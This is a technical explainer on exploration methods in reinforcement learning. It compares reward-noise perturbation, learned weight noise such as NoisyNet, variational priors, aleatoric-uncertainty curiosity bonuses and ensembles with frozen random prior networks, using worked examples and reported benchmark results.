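When rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is a simpler way to choose the noise. *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that adds made-up rewards to its history. For every real reward from an arm, it adds c fair coin flips, each worth 0 or 1. It averages the real and made-up rewards and pulls the arm with the highest average. The flips move every arm's average towards one half by the same proportion, so they don't change which arm is truly best. The noise they add shrinks in proportion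 to one over the square root of the number of pulls.

A fair coin has the largest variance of any reward between 0 and 1, so with c above 1 the flips vary more than the real rewards can, and they can offset low early rewards. Suppose a good arm gives no reward on its first two pulls, and a rival with many pulls averages 0.6. With c = 2, the agent adds four flips to the good arm. If all four are 1, which has a probability of 1/16 at each decision, the good arm's average is 4/6 and the rival's is about 0.53, so the agent tries the good arm again. With c = 0.5, the agent adds only one flip, so the good arm's average can't exceed 1/3. The rival's is about 0.57, so the agent never returns to the good arm.

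An arm that has given no reward can overtake a well-sampled arm only if c is more than about twice that arm's average reward. Setting c above 2 is therefore enough whatever the average, and Kveton and colleagues prove their regret bounds under the same condition. With K arms, n pulls and a smallest gap Δ between the best arm and another, regret is at most of the order of K log(n)/Δ, which is close to the best possible. But the bound also contains a factor of e^(16/(c−2)), which is about 55 for c = 6 and about 10^69 for c = 2.1, one of the values they tested. They believe the factor is much larger than necessary.

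The experiments are more useful for choosing c. On random problems with ten arms and 10,000 pulls, the method with c at 1.1 or 2.1 beat four of five alternatives, and with c = 1.1 it was competitive with the fifth, Thompson sampling. With c = 0.5, regret on arms with rewards of 0 or 1 grew in proportion to the number of pulls, as would happen if some agents had stopped pulling the best arm.

*Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to linear reward models with d features and proves a regret bound of order d√n over n rounds. It also gives a version for yes-or-no rewards. This version adds noise as coin flips, which are valid yes-or-no rewards, so it can use ordinary logistic regression. Bell-shaped noise could turn a reward of 0 into −0.4, which logistic regression isn't designed to fit.

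One noisy fit is as likely to be too low as too high. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Ishfaq, Cui and colleagues, 2021) fits the values M times with separate noise and uses the highest result for each action. This method, LSVI-PHE, makes the estimates optimistic without calculating a bonus. A single fit has a 16% chance of exceeding the noiseless estimate by at least one standard deviation. The chance that at least one fit does so rises to 75% with eight fits and 97% with 20.

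With d features and T total steps, Ishfaq and colleagues prove regret of order d^1.5 H^1.5 √T, the same as for a standard optimistic method. *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2019) had proved a bound for a modified RLSVI that was worse by a factor of √(dH), and left open whether methods based on Thompson sampling need this extra factor. LSVI-PHE avoids it by taking the maximum, which makes the method closer to optimism than to Thompson sampling.

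In practice, the method needs much less noise and fewer fits than the theorem requires. For ten features and a 10% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 260 fits, while Ishfaq and colleagues used eight with a neural network. They also tuned the noise variance, choosing 0.2 for a 12-state task about swimming against a current and 0.00005 for a 10-by-10 version of the grid. After tuning, LSVI-PHE did about as well as the optimistic method on both. The best settings differ by a factor of 4,000, which suggests that a builder can't copy a value from another task.

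The paper's theory for more general models assumes that the noise makes the fit optimistic often enough. The paper verifies this assumption only for linear models, so the theory provides no guarantee for neural networks.

### New noise at every update

The noise fades in these methods because each random number has a weight of about 1/(n + 1) in the final estimate. Many deep learning agents don't average their data this way. They move their estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new target. If such an agent adds a new random number w to each reward, its update for one arm is

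estimate ← (1 − α) × estimate + α(r + w)

Let V be the variance that the added noise causes in the estimate, and let w have variance 1. An update multiplies the old variance by (1 − α)² and adds α². In the long run V stops changing, so

V = (1 − α)²V + α², which gives V = α/(2 − α)

With α = 0.1, V is 0.053, and the standard deviation is 0.23. This is what the posterior would justify after 18 observations, but the agent keeps the same noise after ten thousand. The early noise is wrong in the other direction if the agent starts from a fixed guess:

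| Observations | Posterior standard deviation | Standard deviation from new noise at each update, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The noise grows as the agent's uncertainty shrinks, so it is too small at first, too large later, and the right size only around the eighteenth observation. A smaller step size α lowers the final noise level but makes the early noise even smaller. Making α inversely proportional to the number of observations would solve the problem for a single arm, but a neural network doesn't have a separate step size for each state.

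### Noise that fades with the clock

A common remedy is to reduce the noise on a schedule. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add Gaussian noise to every reward and lower its standard deviation linearly to zero. The setting that worked well on all their tasks reaches zero 30% of the way through training. Halfway through that period, every reward gets noise with half the initial standard deviation, whether the agent has visited the state once or a million times. Rewards in a state it first discovers 40% of the way through training get no noise.

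The method was tested with PPO and SAC, another popular algorithm, which learns from stored data and has an entropy bonus. The PPO version adds new noise as rewards arrive. The SAC version is closer to the refitting procedure, since it stores one random number with each reward and scales it down over time. This means noise in frequently visited states can partly cancel, but there is no random starting guess for states the agent hasn't reached.

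Ma and colleagues prove that one training step on noisy targets increases the average spread of a network's outputs across its inputs without changing their expected mean. The increase depends on the learning rate, the noise variance and the network's gradients, but not on how much data the agent has about a state. They conclude from this that noisy rewards make the agent's paths through the task more varied, both for DQN and for an actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy as well as values.

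This last step is less convincing, because a wider spread of values doesn't always lead to more varied behavior. The proof for DQN assumes that the agent chooses actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely. A larger gap between two values makes such an agent's choice less random.

The experiments are stronger evidence. Ma and colleagues used nine simulated robot tasks, each with dense rewards for progress and with sparse rewards for success only. They tested each trained agent 100 times, and these are some of the average scores:

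| Task and rewards | SAC | SAC with noise | PPO | PPO with noise | Best bonus-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, dense | 442 | 638 | 187 | 713 | 672 |
| Cheetah, dense | 291 | 583 | 298 | 487 | 502 |
| Robot arm picking up an object, dense | 0.07 | 19.0 | 0.07 | 21.9 | 24.5 |
| Hand turning a block, sparse | 0.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 70.6 |
| Hand turning an egg, sparse | 0.6 | 74.2 | 0.9 | 79.3 | 84.5 |
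| Hand turning a pen, sparse | 0.0 | 44.4 | 0.1 | 47.0 | 54.2 |

Adding noise raised performance from near-total failure to a useful level on four of these six tasks. The last column shows the best result from three methods that add a bonus for novelty or learn an additional reward. The better of the two noisy agents beat all three methods on four of the nine dense-reward tasks but on none of the sparse hand tasks, and it often learned more slowly. Its advantage is that it needs no extra networks.

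A test with a car in a valley suggests why the noise helps. The car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and the agent receives a small penalty for using force. Plain SAC learned to avoid the penalty by standing still, while the version with noise covered more of the valley and found the goal. The noise kept the agent from settling on a poor policy too early, but noise doesn't have to be larger in unfamiliar places to do that.

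Ma and colleagues didn't compare their method with one whose noise shrinks with data, such as RLSVI, so their results don't show whether directing the noise at unfamiliar states would have helped more. They acknowledge that their method struggles with extremely sparse rewards and very long tasks, where using uncertainty to guide exploration should matter most.

### Earlier reward noise

An earlier experiment had weaker results. Aenugu (2020), in *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning*, gave PPO random bonuses of up to 0.1 on about half of its steps. This beat plain PPO on 23 of 47 Atari games, roughly what one would expect if the bonuses made no difference overall, although some games improved considerably. Aenugu wanted to find out whether novelty bonuses work partly because they disturb the reward. Aenugu recommends testing them against random noise, but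 didn't do so in this experiment and names the omission as a major limitation.

*Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues, 2019) does vary the noise from one action to another, but according to how much the rewards vary. Its example uses agents with a constant learning rate and two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that gives 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5. All the agents started with correct values and preferred the better arm, but all eventually settled on the arm that gives 0. Vivanti and colleagues attribute this to runs of bad luck on the better arm, after which these agents get stuck like the greedy agents described earlier. In a similar example with some variation in both arms, *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (Vivanti, 2021) shows an agent stuck on the worse arm from episode 40 to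 episode 320.

Their remedy is to add noise to the steadier arm's rewards until both arms vary equally. Most of the agents then ended up on the better arm, because the noise sometimes lowered their estimate of the worse one enough for them to switch. However, the amount of noise depends on aleatoric uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty. An arm that has given exactly the same reward a thousand times gets the most noise, even though the agent has the least epistemic uncertainty about it.

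## Letting a network learn the size of its own noise

Methods that add noise to rewards leave the builder to choose its size, and the best choice can differ by a factor of thousands between tasks. Researchers use the term "learned noise" for two designs that try to learn the size during training instead. A network can add random numbers to its own weights and learn their scale, or it can predict how widely outcomes vary as well as their average. These designs measure different things, so once an agent has pulled an arm thousands of times, the weight noise for that arm should be close to zero, while the predicted spread should match the true spread of the payouts, however large.

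### A layer with noisy weights

A neural network layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants called biases. Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, introduced a method named NoisyNet, which replaces each weight in the network's final layers with

w = μ + σε

Here μ is the weight's learned average, σ is its learned scale, and ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 (unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy). Biases get the same treatment. For inputs x, the whole layer computes

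y = (μ_w + σ_w ⊙ ε_w) x + μ_b + σ_b ⊙ ε_b

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the subscripts w and b mark weights and biases.

Gradient descent can train σ because each update treats ε as a fixed number. If the slope of the loss with respect to w is g, its slope with respect to μ is also g, and its slope with respect to σ is gε. Suppose μ is 0.5, σ is 0.2 and the network should predict a reward of 1. A draw of ε = 1.5 makes the weight 0.8, so g is 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4 and the slope for σ is −0.6. The update therefore increases σ. The equally likely draw of −1.5 makes the weight 0.2, so g is −1.6 and the slope for σ is +2.4. This update reduces σ by four times as much as the other increases it.

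Fortunato and colleagues removed ε-greedy exploration from two value-learning agents, DQN and a variant called Dueling. They removed the entropy bonus from a third agent, A3C, which learns a policy directly. The noisy weights then provided all the added exploration. These are the scores on 57 Atari games, where 0 is random play and 100 is human level:

| Agent | Median, original | Median, NoisyNet | Mean, original | Mean, NoisyNet |
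|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83 | 123 | 319 | 379 |
| Dueling | 132 | 172 | 524 | 633 |
| A3C | 80 | 94 | 293 | 347 |

The method also adds little computation. It doubles the parameters in the noisy layers, but a shortcut generates the noise from one random number per input and one per output. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs then needs 1,024 random numbers, instead of 262,656 if each weight and bias had its own. NoisyNet later became the exploration method in Rainbow, a widely used combination of improvements to DQN.

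These scores are good evidence that noisy weights can replace ε-greedy exploration on Atari, but weak evidence that σ measures what the agent doesn't know. Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge that the noise also changes the training loss, so some of the gain may come from easier optimization. They also warn that the distribution over weights need not approach a posterior. Their DQN agent draws new weights before every action, so it can't keep one guess for an entire episode, as the 20-step grid requires.

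Other researchers have nevertheless used σ as a measure of uncertainty. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, give the formula. If φ(s) is the list of features that the network computes for state s, the variance of an action's value is

φ(s)ᵀ diag(σ_w²) φ(s) + σ_b²

which is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight, plus the variance of the bias. Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, built an agent that asks an expert what to do when this variance is high compared with recent steps. It learned faster than agents that received the same number of demonstrations passively. Whether the variance deserves this trust depends on what training does to σ.

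### Why training removes the noise

Consider a reward model with a single weight w, which is its prediction for one arm. If the arm pays y, the expected squared error over the random draws of ε is

E[(w − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

The cross term, 2(μ − y)σε, averages to zero because ε does. This leaves the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the noise. Any noise increases the loss, so the best σ is always zero.

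For the three payouts in the earlier example, 0.9, 0.2 and 1.3, the best μ is their average, 0.8. With that μ, the average squared error is 0.21 without noise and 0.46 with σ = 0.5. But if the prior and the payout noise both have variance 1, the posterior standard deviation after three payouts is exactly 0.5. The loss is lowest at zero noise after any number of payouts, because the σ² term doesn't depend on that number.

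*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves the same result when the target is itself uncertain. If the prediction and the target vary independently, minimizing their squared difference makes their averages equal and reduces the prediction's variance to zero, however large the target's variance is.

How far σ has fallen depends on the number of updates. With a step size of η, each update multiplies σ by 1 − 2η on average. Suppose an agent has pulled an arm once, stored the payout and trained on it a thousand times with η = 0.001. On average, σ falls from 0.5 to 0.07, while the posterior standard deviation is 0.71. An untried arm with its own weight keeps its σ of 0.5 because no update changes that weight.

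A noisy layer can therefore pass a quick test, since it shows more noise for untried arms than for familiar ones. It fails on the arms in between, where the agent has little data but has trained on it many times. Chen and colleagues' rule gives some protection because it compares the variance only with recent values. If every σ shrank in proportion, the agent would still ask for help in the same states. But σ shrinks fastest for the weights that training uses most, so the ranking of states by variance can also change.

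Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, has the opposite problem. Some researchers treat the variation it causes as a posterior. Osband and colleagues prove that with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the entire dataset leaves this variation unchanged. An agent that relies on it therefore can't distinguish one set of observations from a thousand sets that agree.

### Why the noise may take a long time to disappear

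Fortunato and colleagues expected the noise to vanish. To check, they tracked the average size of σ in the DQN version on five games. It fell in the last layer in all five, but in the layer before that it fell only in Pong and Beam Rider and rose in the other three.

Value learning doesn't give the network a reason to keep the noise. The targets contain noise as well, but they come from a separate copy of the network that the update leaves alone, so their variance only adds a constant to the loss. What moving targets can do is cause a delay. In the one-weight model, the slope of the loss with respect to σ is

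2(μ − y)ε + 2σε²

The second term averages 2σ and always pulls σ towards zero. The first averages zero but varies widely when the prediction is far off. If the prediction is off by 1 and σ is 0.02, the pull averages 0.04, while the first term has a standard deviation of 2. This random variation is much larger than the pull, so σ drifts up or down until the predictions settle. In value learning they settle slowly, because every improvement to a later estimate changes the earlier targets.

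This drift may explain why the noise grew on three games. Fortunato and colleagues measured the average absolute value of σ, and random drift from a small starting value increases it. The layer's position may also matter, since noise in the second-to-last layer does little harm if the last layer gives it small weights.

Random rewards can prevent σ from reaching zero even when the targets don't move. In the one-weight model, σ ends up fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about √η times the typical prediction error, or 0.03 for a step size of 0.001 and an error of 1. As with new reward noise at every update, the remaining noise depends on the step size and the randomness of the payouts. It may usefully keep an agent from settling too early, but it persists for reasons unrelated to how much data the agent has.

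### Adding a prior

Variational inference fixes this by penalizing certainty. The builder chooses a simple family of distributions, here bell curves with mean μ and variance σ², and trains the network to find the member closest to the posterior. The penalty is a second term in the loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned distribution is from the prior.

Let the payouts have noise variance s², and let the prior for the weight have mean 0 and variance s₀². After n payouts, the loss is

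[ Σ(yᵢ − μ)² + nσ² ] / (2s²) + ½ [ (σ² + μ²)/s₀² − 1 − ln(σ²/s₀²) ]

The first part is the squared error from before, scaled by the payout noise. The second is the divergence. Its logarithm makes the loss grow without limit as σ approaches zero, so the network can no longer remove the noise completely. At the best σ², the slope is zero:

n/s² + 1/s₀² − 1/σ² = 0, which gives σ² = 1/(n/s² + 1/s₀²)

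This is exactly the posterior variance. If s and s₀ are both 1, three payouts give σ² = 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, and 99 payouts give 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01. Less random payouts make the noise fade sooner:

| Payouts seen | Best σ if s = 1 | Best σ if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

To get these numbers, the builder needs reasonable values for s and s₀ and has to weight the divergence correctly. Most training code averages the error over the data instead of summing it, and the divergence then has to be divided by n. If the builder instead multiplies it by a constant c, the best variance becomes 1/(1/(cs²) + 1/s₀²), which is the right variance for 1/c observations, regardless of how many there are. With c = 0.01, the network is as confident as it should be after 100 payouts, whether it has trained on one or a million. The count n should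 include each observation only once, however often the agent replays it.

Aravindan and Lee (2021), in *State-Aware Variational Thompson Sampling for Deep Q-Networks*, derive a loss of this form for DQN, with a prior variance of 1 for every weight. They then drop the divergence, reasoning that the data outweigh it over several million interactions, which leaves the loss that NoisyNet minimizes. This is a fair approximation for a weight informed by a million observations, where the best σ is 0.001 if s is 1, but a poor one for a weight that matters only in a state the agent has visited three times, where σ should still be 0.5.

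Their own method, SANE, also omits the divergence but lets the noise depend on the state. A small extra network takes the state as input and outputs one σ for all the noisy weights. This is meant to reduce noise where a wrong action ends the game, such as just before a collision, and allow more where mistakes do little harm.

Aravindan and Lee chose eight Atari games with both kinds of situation and trained each agent three times per game. With the noise left on during testing, two versions of SANE averaged 6.4 and 6.2 on a scale where 1 is human level, and NoisyNet averaged 4.6. With the noise off, the SANE versions scored 4.9 and 5.5, and NoisyNet scored 4.3. The result supports adapting noise to the state, but SANE's noise depends on how harmful a mistake would be. For an unfamiliar state, the extra network has to extrapolate, and the loss does not train it to output a large σ there.

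### Learned weight noise in language models

A recent method for language models keeps the divergence. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, trained models with seven billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program can check. The standard algorithm, GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all 16 are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem. The best variant of the new method, C3PO, divides the 16 answers among four noisy copies of the model. The noise for each weight has a standard deviation of

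σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

where h is a running estimate of how sharply the loss curves when that weight changes, δ is a small constant, and λ plays the part of the number of observations. A weight gets less noise if changing it would do more damage.

C3PO averaged 44.0% on six mathematics benchmarks with one model and 46.9% with another, compared with 43.0% and 45.4% for GRPO. C3PO did worse than GRPO when Venkatkrishna and colleagues replaced the learned noise with fixed noise of the same overall size, so learning which weights should get more noise helped. But the builder still chooses λ, which is one billion by default. With the first model, dividing λ by ten made training collapse to a score of zero, and multiplying it by ten lowered the average to 41.4%. Since λ stays constant during training, this noise doesn't fade as data accumulates.

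*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one noise size for all the weights and doesn't train it. Before each batch, the unperturbed model writes two trial answers to every problem. If the answers are more alike than usual and the model is more confident in them, a scheduler increases the noise. This can restore variety when a model keeps repeating itself, but it also increases the noise when a model is confident because it has learned the right answer.

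### Where a prior on the weights falls short

A correctly weighted divergence gives the exact posterior for one weight, but not always for several. Most methods give each weight independent noise, which can hide large gaps in what the agent knows.

Suppose each action has two features, and the payout noise and the prior on each weight have variance 1. The agent has tried only the action with features (1, 1), 99 times, so it has learned a lot about the sum of the two weights and nothing about their difference. For an untried action with features (1, −1), the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1.41. With independent noise, the best σ for each weight is 0.1, which gives the untried action a standard deviation of 0.14. The familiar action also gets 0.14, so the agent is as confident about an action its data gives no information about as it is about one it has tried 99 times.

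*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes the same weakness in neural networks, which often show too little uncertainty in gaps between clusters of data. Its solution is to put the prior on the data. The agent draws made-up observations from a distribution the builder chooses, gives random weights to the real and made-up data, and fits the network to the mixture. After n real observations, the expected total weight of the made-up data is (a + 1)/(a + 1 + n), where a is the strength of the prior. With a = 1, this is 40% after three observations and 2% after 99. Where there is no real data, the made-up observations still determine the fit, so predictions there keep varying from one fit to the next.

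Vashishtha's agent uses one such fit for each episode. It solved treasure grids of up to 50 steps, and the number of episodes it needed grew roughly as the length to the power 1.45. But the builder has to choose made-up data with plausible rewards, which is easier for a grid than for images or text.

Value learning has a further problem that a prior doesn't solve. Osband and colleagues describe a state that always leads to a second state with no reward in between. The two values are equal, so the agent should be equally uncertain about both. But after 99 visits to the first state, the variational formula with s = s₀ = 1 gives that state a σ of 0.1, even if the second state's value has a standard deviation of 1. This happens because the formula treats each target as an observation with independent noise.

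The prediction and its target have to vary together to preserve the uncertainty. Randomized least-squares value iteration does this by carrying each random draw back through all the earlier states. NoisyNet instead uses separate draws for the prediction and the target, because sharing one draw would bias the loss. A reward model doesn't bootstrap, so the variational fix suits it better than it suits a value function.

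### Predicting how much outcomes vary

The other kind of learned noise is a prediction about the world. The network has two outputs for each action, an average μ and a variance v, and training minimizes

(y − μ)²/v + ln v

The first term penalizes predicting a small variance when errors are large, and the second penalizes predicting a large variance everywhere. The best v is the average squared error. For an arm with many payouts, this is the variance of the payouts, so v measures aleatoric uncertainty.

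With little data, v can be misleading in a way that matters for exploration. After one payout, the network can set μ to that payout and v to almost zero. If it fits n payouts from an arm as closely as possible, v averages (n − 1)/n times the true variance. With a true variance and a prior variance of 1, the two kinds of uncertainty move in opposite directions:

| Payouts seen | Posterior variance of the average | Average predicted outcome variance |
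|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An agent that used v as a measure of its epistemic uncertainty would stop exploring one arm after a single try and keep exploring another after 99 tries.

The same confusion can arise with distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent predicts the whole distribution of future reward instead of just the average. Osband and colleagues show that for a fair coin, the predicted outcomes stay split between 0 and 1 however many tosses the agent has seen.

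### The noisy television problem

Many novelty bonuses reward the agent for failing to predict its next observation. This works as long as errors shrink with experience. A television showing random images produces large errors forever, so the agent keeps watching it instead of exploring. An agent that seeks high predicted variance has the same problem.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a noisy screen that is already on from one the agent can switch on. The second is more dangerous because the agent can produce unlimited unpredictability. In a reward model, the equivalent is an arm with highly variable payouts, which the agent can pull indefinitely without the payouts becoming predictable.

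An agent can get stuck seeking noise even without an artificial television. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite. The banks move to random places each time the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent rewarded only for prediction error learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

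### Subtracting predicted randomness

An earlier version of that work, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), splits the expected squared prediction error into three parts. Noise is the randomness of the outcome, bias is the model's systematic error, and variance is how much its predictions depend on the particular data it has seen. A curious agent should seek high variance, because more data reduces it, but the agent observes only the total error.

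Their aleatoric mapping agent estimates the noise and subtracts it. One network predicts both the next observation and the variance of each part of it, and the exploration bonus is

bonus = squared prediction error − η × predicted variance

where η is now a setting that controls how much the agent subtracts. Suppose random pixels produce an average squared error of 0.08. Once the network predicts a variance of 0.08 and η is 1, the average bonus falls to zero. A new corridor with a squared error of 0.05 and a predicted variance of 0.01 gives a bonus of 0.04, so the agent goes there instead.

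The 2022 version tested this on a set of small connected rooms. If the agent chose an otherwise useless action, random values replaced about half of its next observation. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. Random network distillation also explored poorly with the noise. That method rewards errors in copying the output of a fixed random network instead of errors in predicting the future, and many researchers had considered it safe from noisy televisions.

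The results were similar in Mario and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. The aleatoric mapping agent did clearly better than every alternative, including one based on disagreement between several networks. Without the extra action, two established curiosity methods did better than it did. In Bank Heist, two of the agent's five runs explored the maze well, two did extremely well and one stopped exploring.

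The method needs an accurate variance estimate, and here the settings matter. A second setting, λ, multiplies the logarithm in the training loss, which makes the best predicted variance equal to the average squared error divided by λ. With λ = 10, the network predicts only a tenth of the true variance, and 90% of the noise stays in the bonus when η is 1. Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted the new places the agent visited in the connected rooms:

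| λ | η | New places with noisy action | New places without noisy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 107 | 115 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 85 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 44 |

In theory, λ = 1 should cancel the noise exactly, but this setting failed almost completely. Mavor-Parker and colleagues think the task's sparse observations keep the network's variance predictions too low, so they lowered λ to raise them. They also clipped the bonus between 0 and 1, in case the network overestimated the variance.

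Clipping negative bonuses to zero is riskier for a reward model, which predicts a single number. If the payout is normally distributed with variance 1 and the variance estimate is perfect, the bonus averages zero without clipping. With clipping it averages 0.48, so the agent receives nearly half of the noise variance as a reward for exploring.

A harder problem is that the agent most needs the variance estimate in unfamiliar places, where the estimate is least reliable. If the network wrongly predicts a variance of 0.06 in the new corridor, the bonus is −0.01, which discourages the agent from going there. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the policy's randomness helped their agents overcome misleading bonuses.

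### Rewarding progress instead of error

Hou and colleagues avoid estimating the noise. Their method, learning progress monitoring, gives the agent a bonus when its predictions improve:

bonus = expected log error before the last update − log error now

One network predicts the next observation. A second, trained on a store of recent errors, predicts the first network's error before its latest update. If an update halves the error in a corridor from 0.08 to 0.04, the bonus there is ln 2, or about 0.69. In front of the television, the error is about 0.08 before and after the update, so the average bonus is close to zero. The method doesn't need to distinguish error caused by randomness from error caused by a model too simple to learn the pattern, since the agent can't reduce either.

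The bonus is provably at least proportional to the information gained about the model, and it is zero when there is nothing to gain. The proof assumes bell-shaped observation noise and a model that fits the data about as well as possible. It gives only a lower limit on the bonus, so a large bonus doesn't guarantee a large gain in information.

In a test with images of handwritten digits, the new method's bonus reached zero for both predictable and random images after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent took about 400 steps and favored the random images in the meantime. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, the new method averaged 1,348 places across versions with and without noise, 7.6% more than the next best method, although a different method did best in the version without noise.

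A driving task shows the trade-off more clearly. The agent had to explore a valley, and in the noisy version one action froze the car and returned random observations. These are the shares of the valley's positions and speeds that each agent covered:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement between networks | 91% | 61% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
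| Aleatoric mapping | 33% | 13% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but it covered less than several other methods without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because the reported margin around its score is almost 15 points over five runs. The evidence from Montezuma's Revenge is more encouraging, because the agent reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the alternatives needed at least 40 million.

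Learning progress works only if the model improves quickly enough for the agent to detect it. If a pattern takes thousands of examples before predictions improve, it gives no bonus at first, and the agent can't tell it apart from the television. The agent also gets no bonus until its store of recent errors is full. And if the model forgets an old region while training on a new one, the agent can return and receive a bonus for relearning it.

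### Using both kinds in a reward model

A reward model can use the predicted outcome variance without treating it as a reason to explore. The variational formula needs the payout noise s, and the predicted variance can supply it separately for each action. Suppose one arm's payouts have a standard deviation of 0.1, another's have a standard deviation of 2.5, and the prior on each arm's average has a standard deviation of 1. After 99 pulls each, σ should be 0.01 for the first arm and 0.24 for the second. The agent should explore the more random arm more because each pull reveals less about its average. After 10,000 pulls, that arm's σ falls to 0.025, so the agent doesn't keep exploring it indefinitely.

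Predicting too small a variance is dangerous at the start. If the network fits a single payout closely and predicts a variance of 0.01, the formula gives a σ of 0.1. If the true variance is 1, σ should be 0.71. The agent would be overconfident about an arm it had tried only once, so the builder should start with a high value for s and let the network lower it only after several payouts.

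## Using ensembles with fixed random parts

Training pulls the noise on a network's weights towards zero, however little data the agent has. An ensemble avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on noise. It consists of several separately trained networks, called members, and the agent takes the spread of their predictions as its uncertainty. The members should agree where there is data and disagree elsewhere, but they often agree everywhere. The main remedy is to add a frozen random network to each member.

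### Why ordinary ensembles agree too much

The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in their random starting weights. In their paper on randomized prior functions, Osband and colleagues trained one on eleven points along a line, all with a target of zero except the last. The members fitted the points, and their predictions matched almost everywhere, even far outside the data. Giving each member its own resampled copy of the data made their predictions differ to the right of the last point but not to the left, because resampling a set of zeros gives only zeros. An agent that has never received a reward has the same problem. Every member may predict zero for every action, and then the agent has no incentive to take actions it hasn't tried.

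Larger models can make this worse by reducing the disagreement between ensemble members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) replaced each of ten members with the average of a smaller ensemble, and the disagreement shrank as these smaller ensembles grew from 1 network to 64. This is expected because averaging 64 independent predictions divides their standard deviation by eight. Ensembles of single networks showed a similar pattern as the networks got wider. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks for graph data ended up with different weights but nearly the same predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew.

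### Adding a frozen random network

With the remedy, member k predicts

prediction_k(x) = f_k(x) + p_k(x)

where f_k is trainable and p_k is a random network that never changes. Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the data.

Suppose a reward model has a single input x and its data forms two clusters, one near x = 1 with rewards of about 0.2 and one near x = 5 with rewards of about 0.6. The table follows three members, assuming that each trained part runs in a straight line between the clusters:

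| Member | Frozen part at x = 1, 3, 5 | Trained part at x = 1, 3, 5 | Prediction at x = 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 | −0.3, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.2, −0.2, 0.6 |
| B | −0.4, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 1.4, 0.6 |
| C | 0.1, 0.2, −0.5 | 0.1, 0.6, 1.1 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 |

At both clusters, the trained part cancels the frozen part and the members agree. There is no data at x = 3 to make the trained part do this, so the members' predictions there have a standard deviation of 0.81. A Thompson sampling agent picks one member at random and acts on its predictions. If it picks B or C, it tries x = 3.

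The members also need different data, because otherwise they could make identical predictions for an arm after a single random payout. Osband and colleagues add noise to each member's targets or resample its data. For a linear model with noisy targets and a suitable penalty on the trained weights, each member is an exact draw from the posterior, as with the random starting guesses described earlier.

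With neural networks, using a frozen network works much better than pulling each member's weights towards a random starting guess. Osband and colleagues compared the two methods on treasure grids of 5 to 60 steps, using 20 members and a chest that always held treasure. As in randomized least-squares value iteration, the agent kept one guess for each episode, here by following a single member. Pulling the weights towards a starting guess helped little or not at all. With frozen networks, the agent solved the large grids, and its learning time grew roughly with the cube of the length. Osband and colleagues suggest that a penalty on a large number of weights barely controls the network's output, while a frozen network changes the output directly. NoisyNet and dropout did not scale to large grids, even after tuning.

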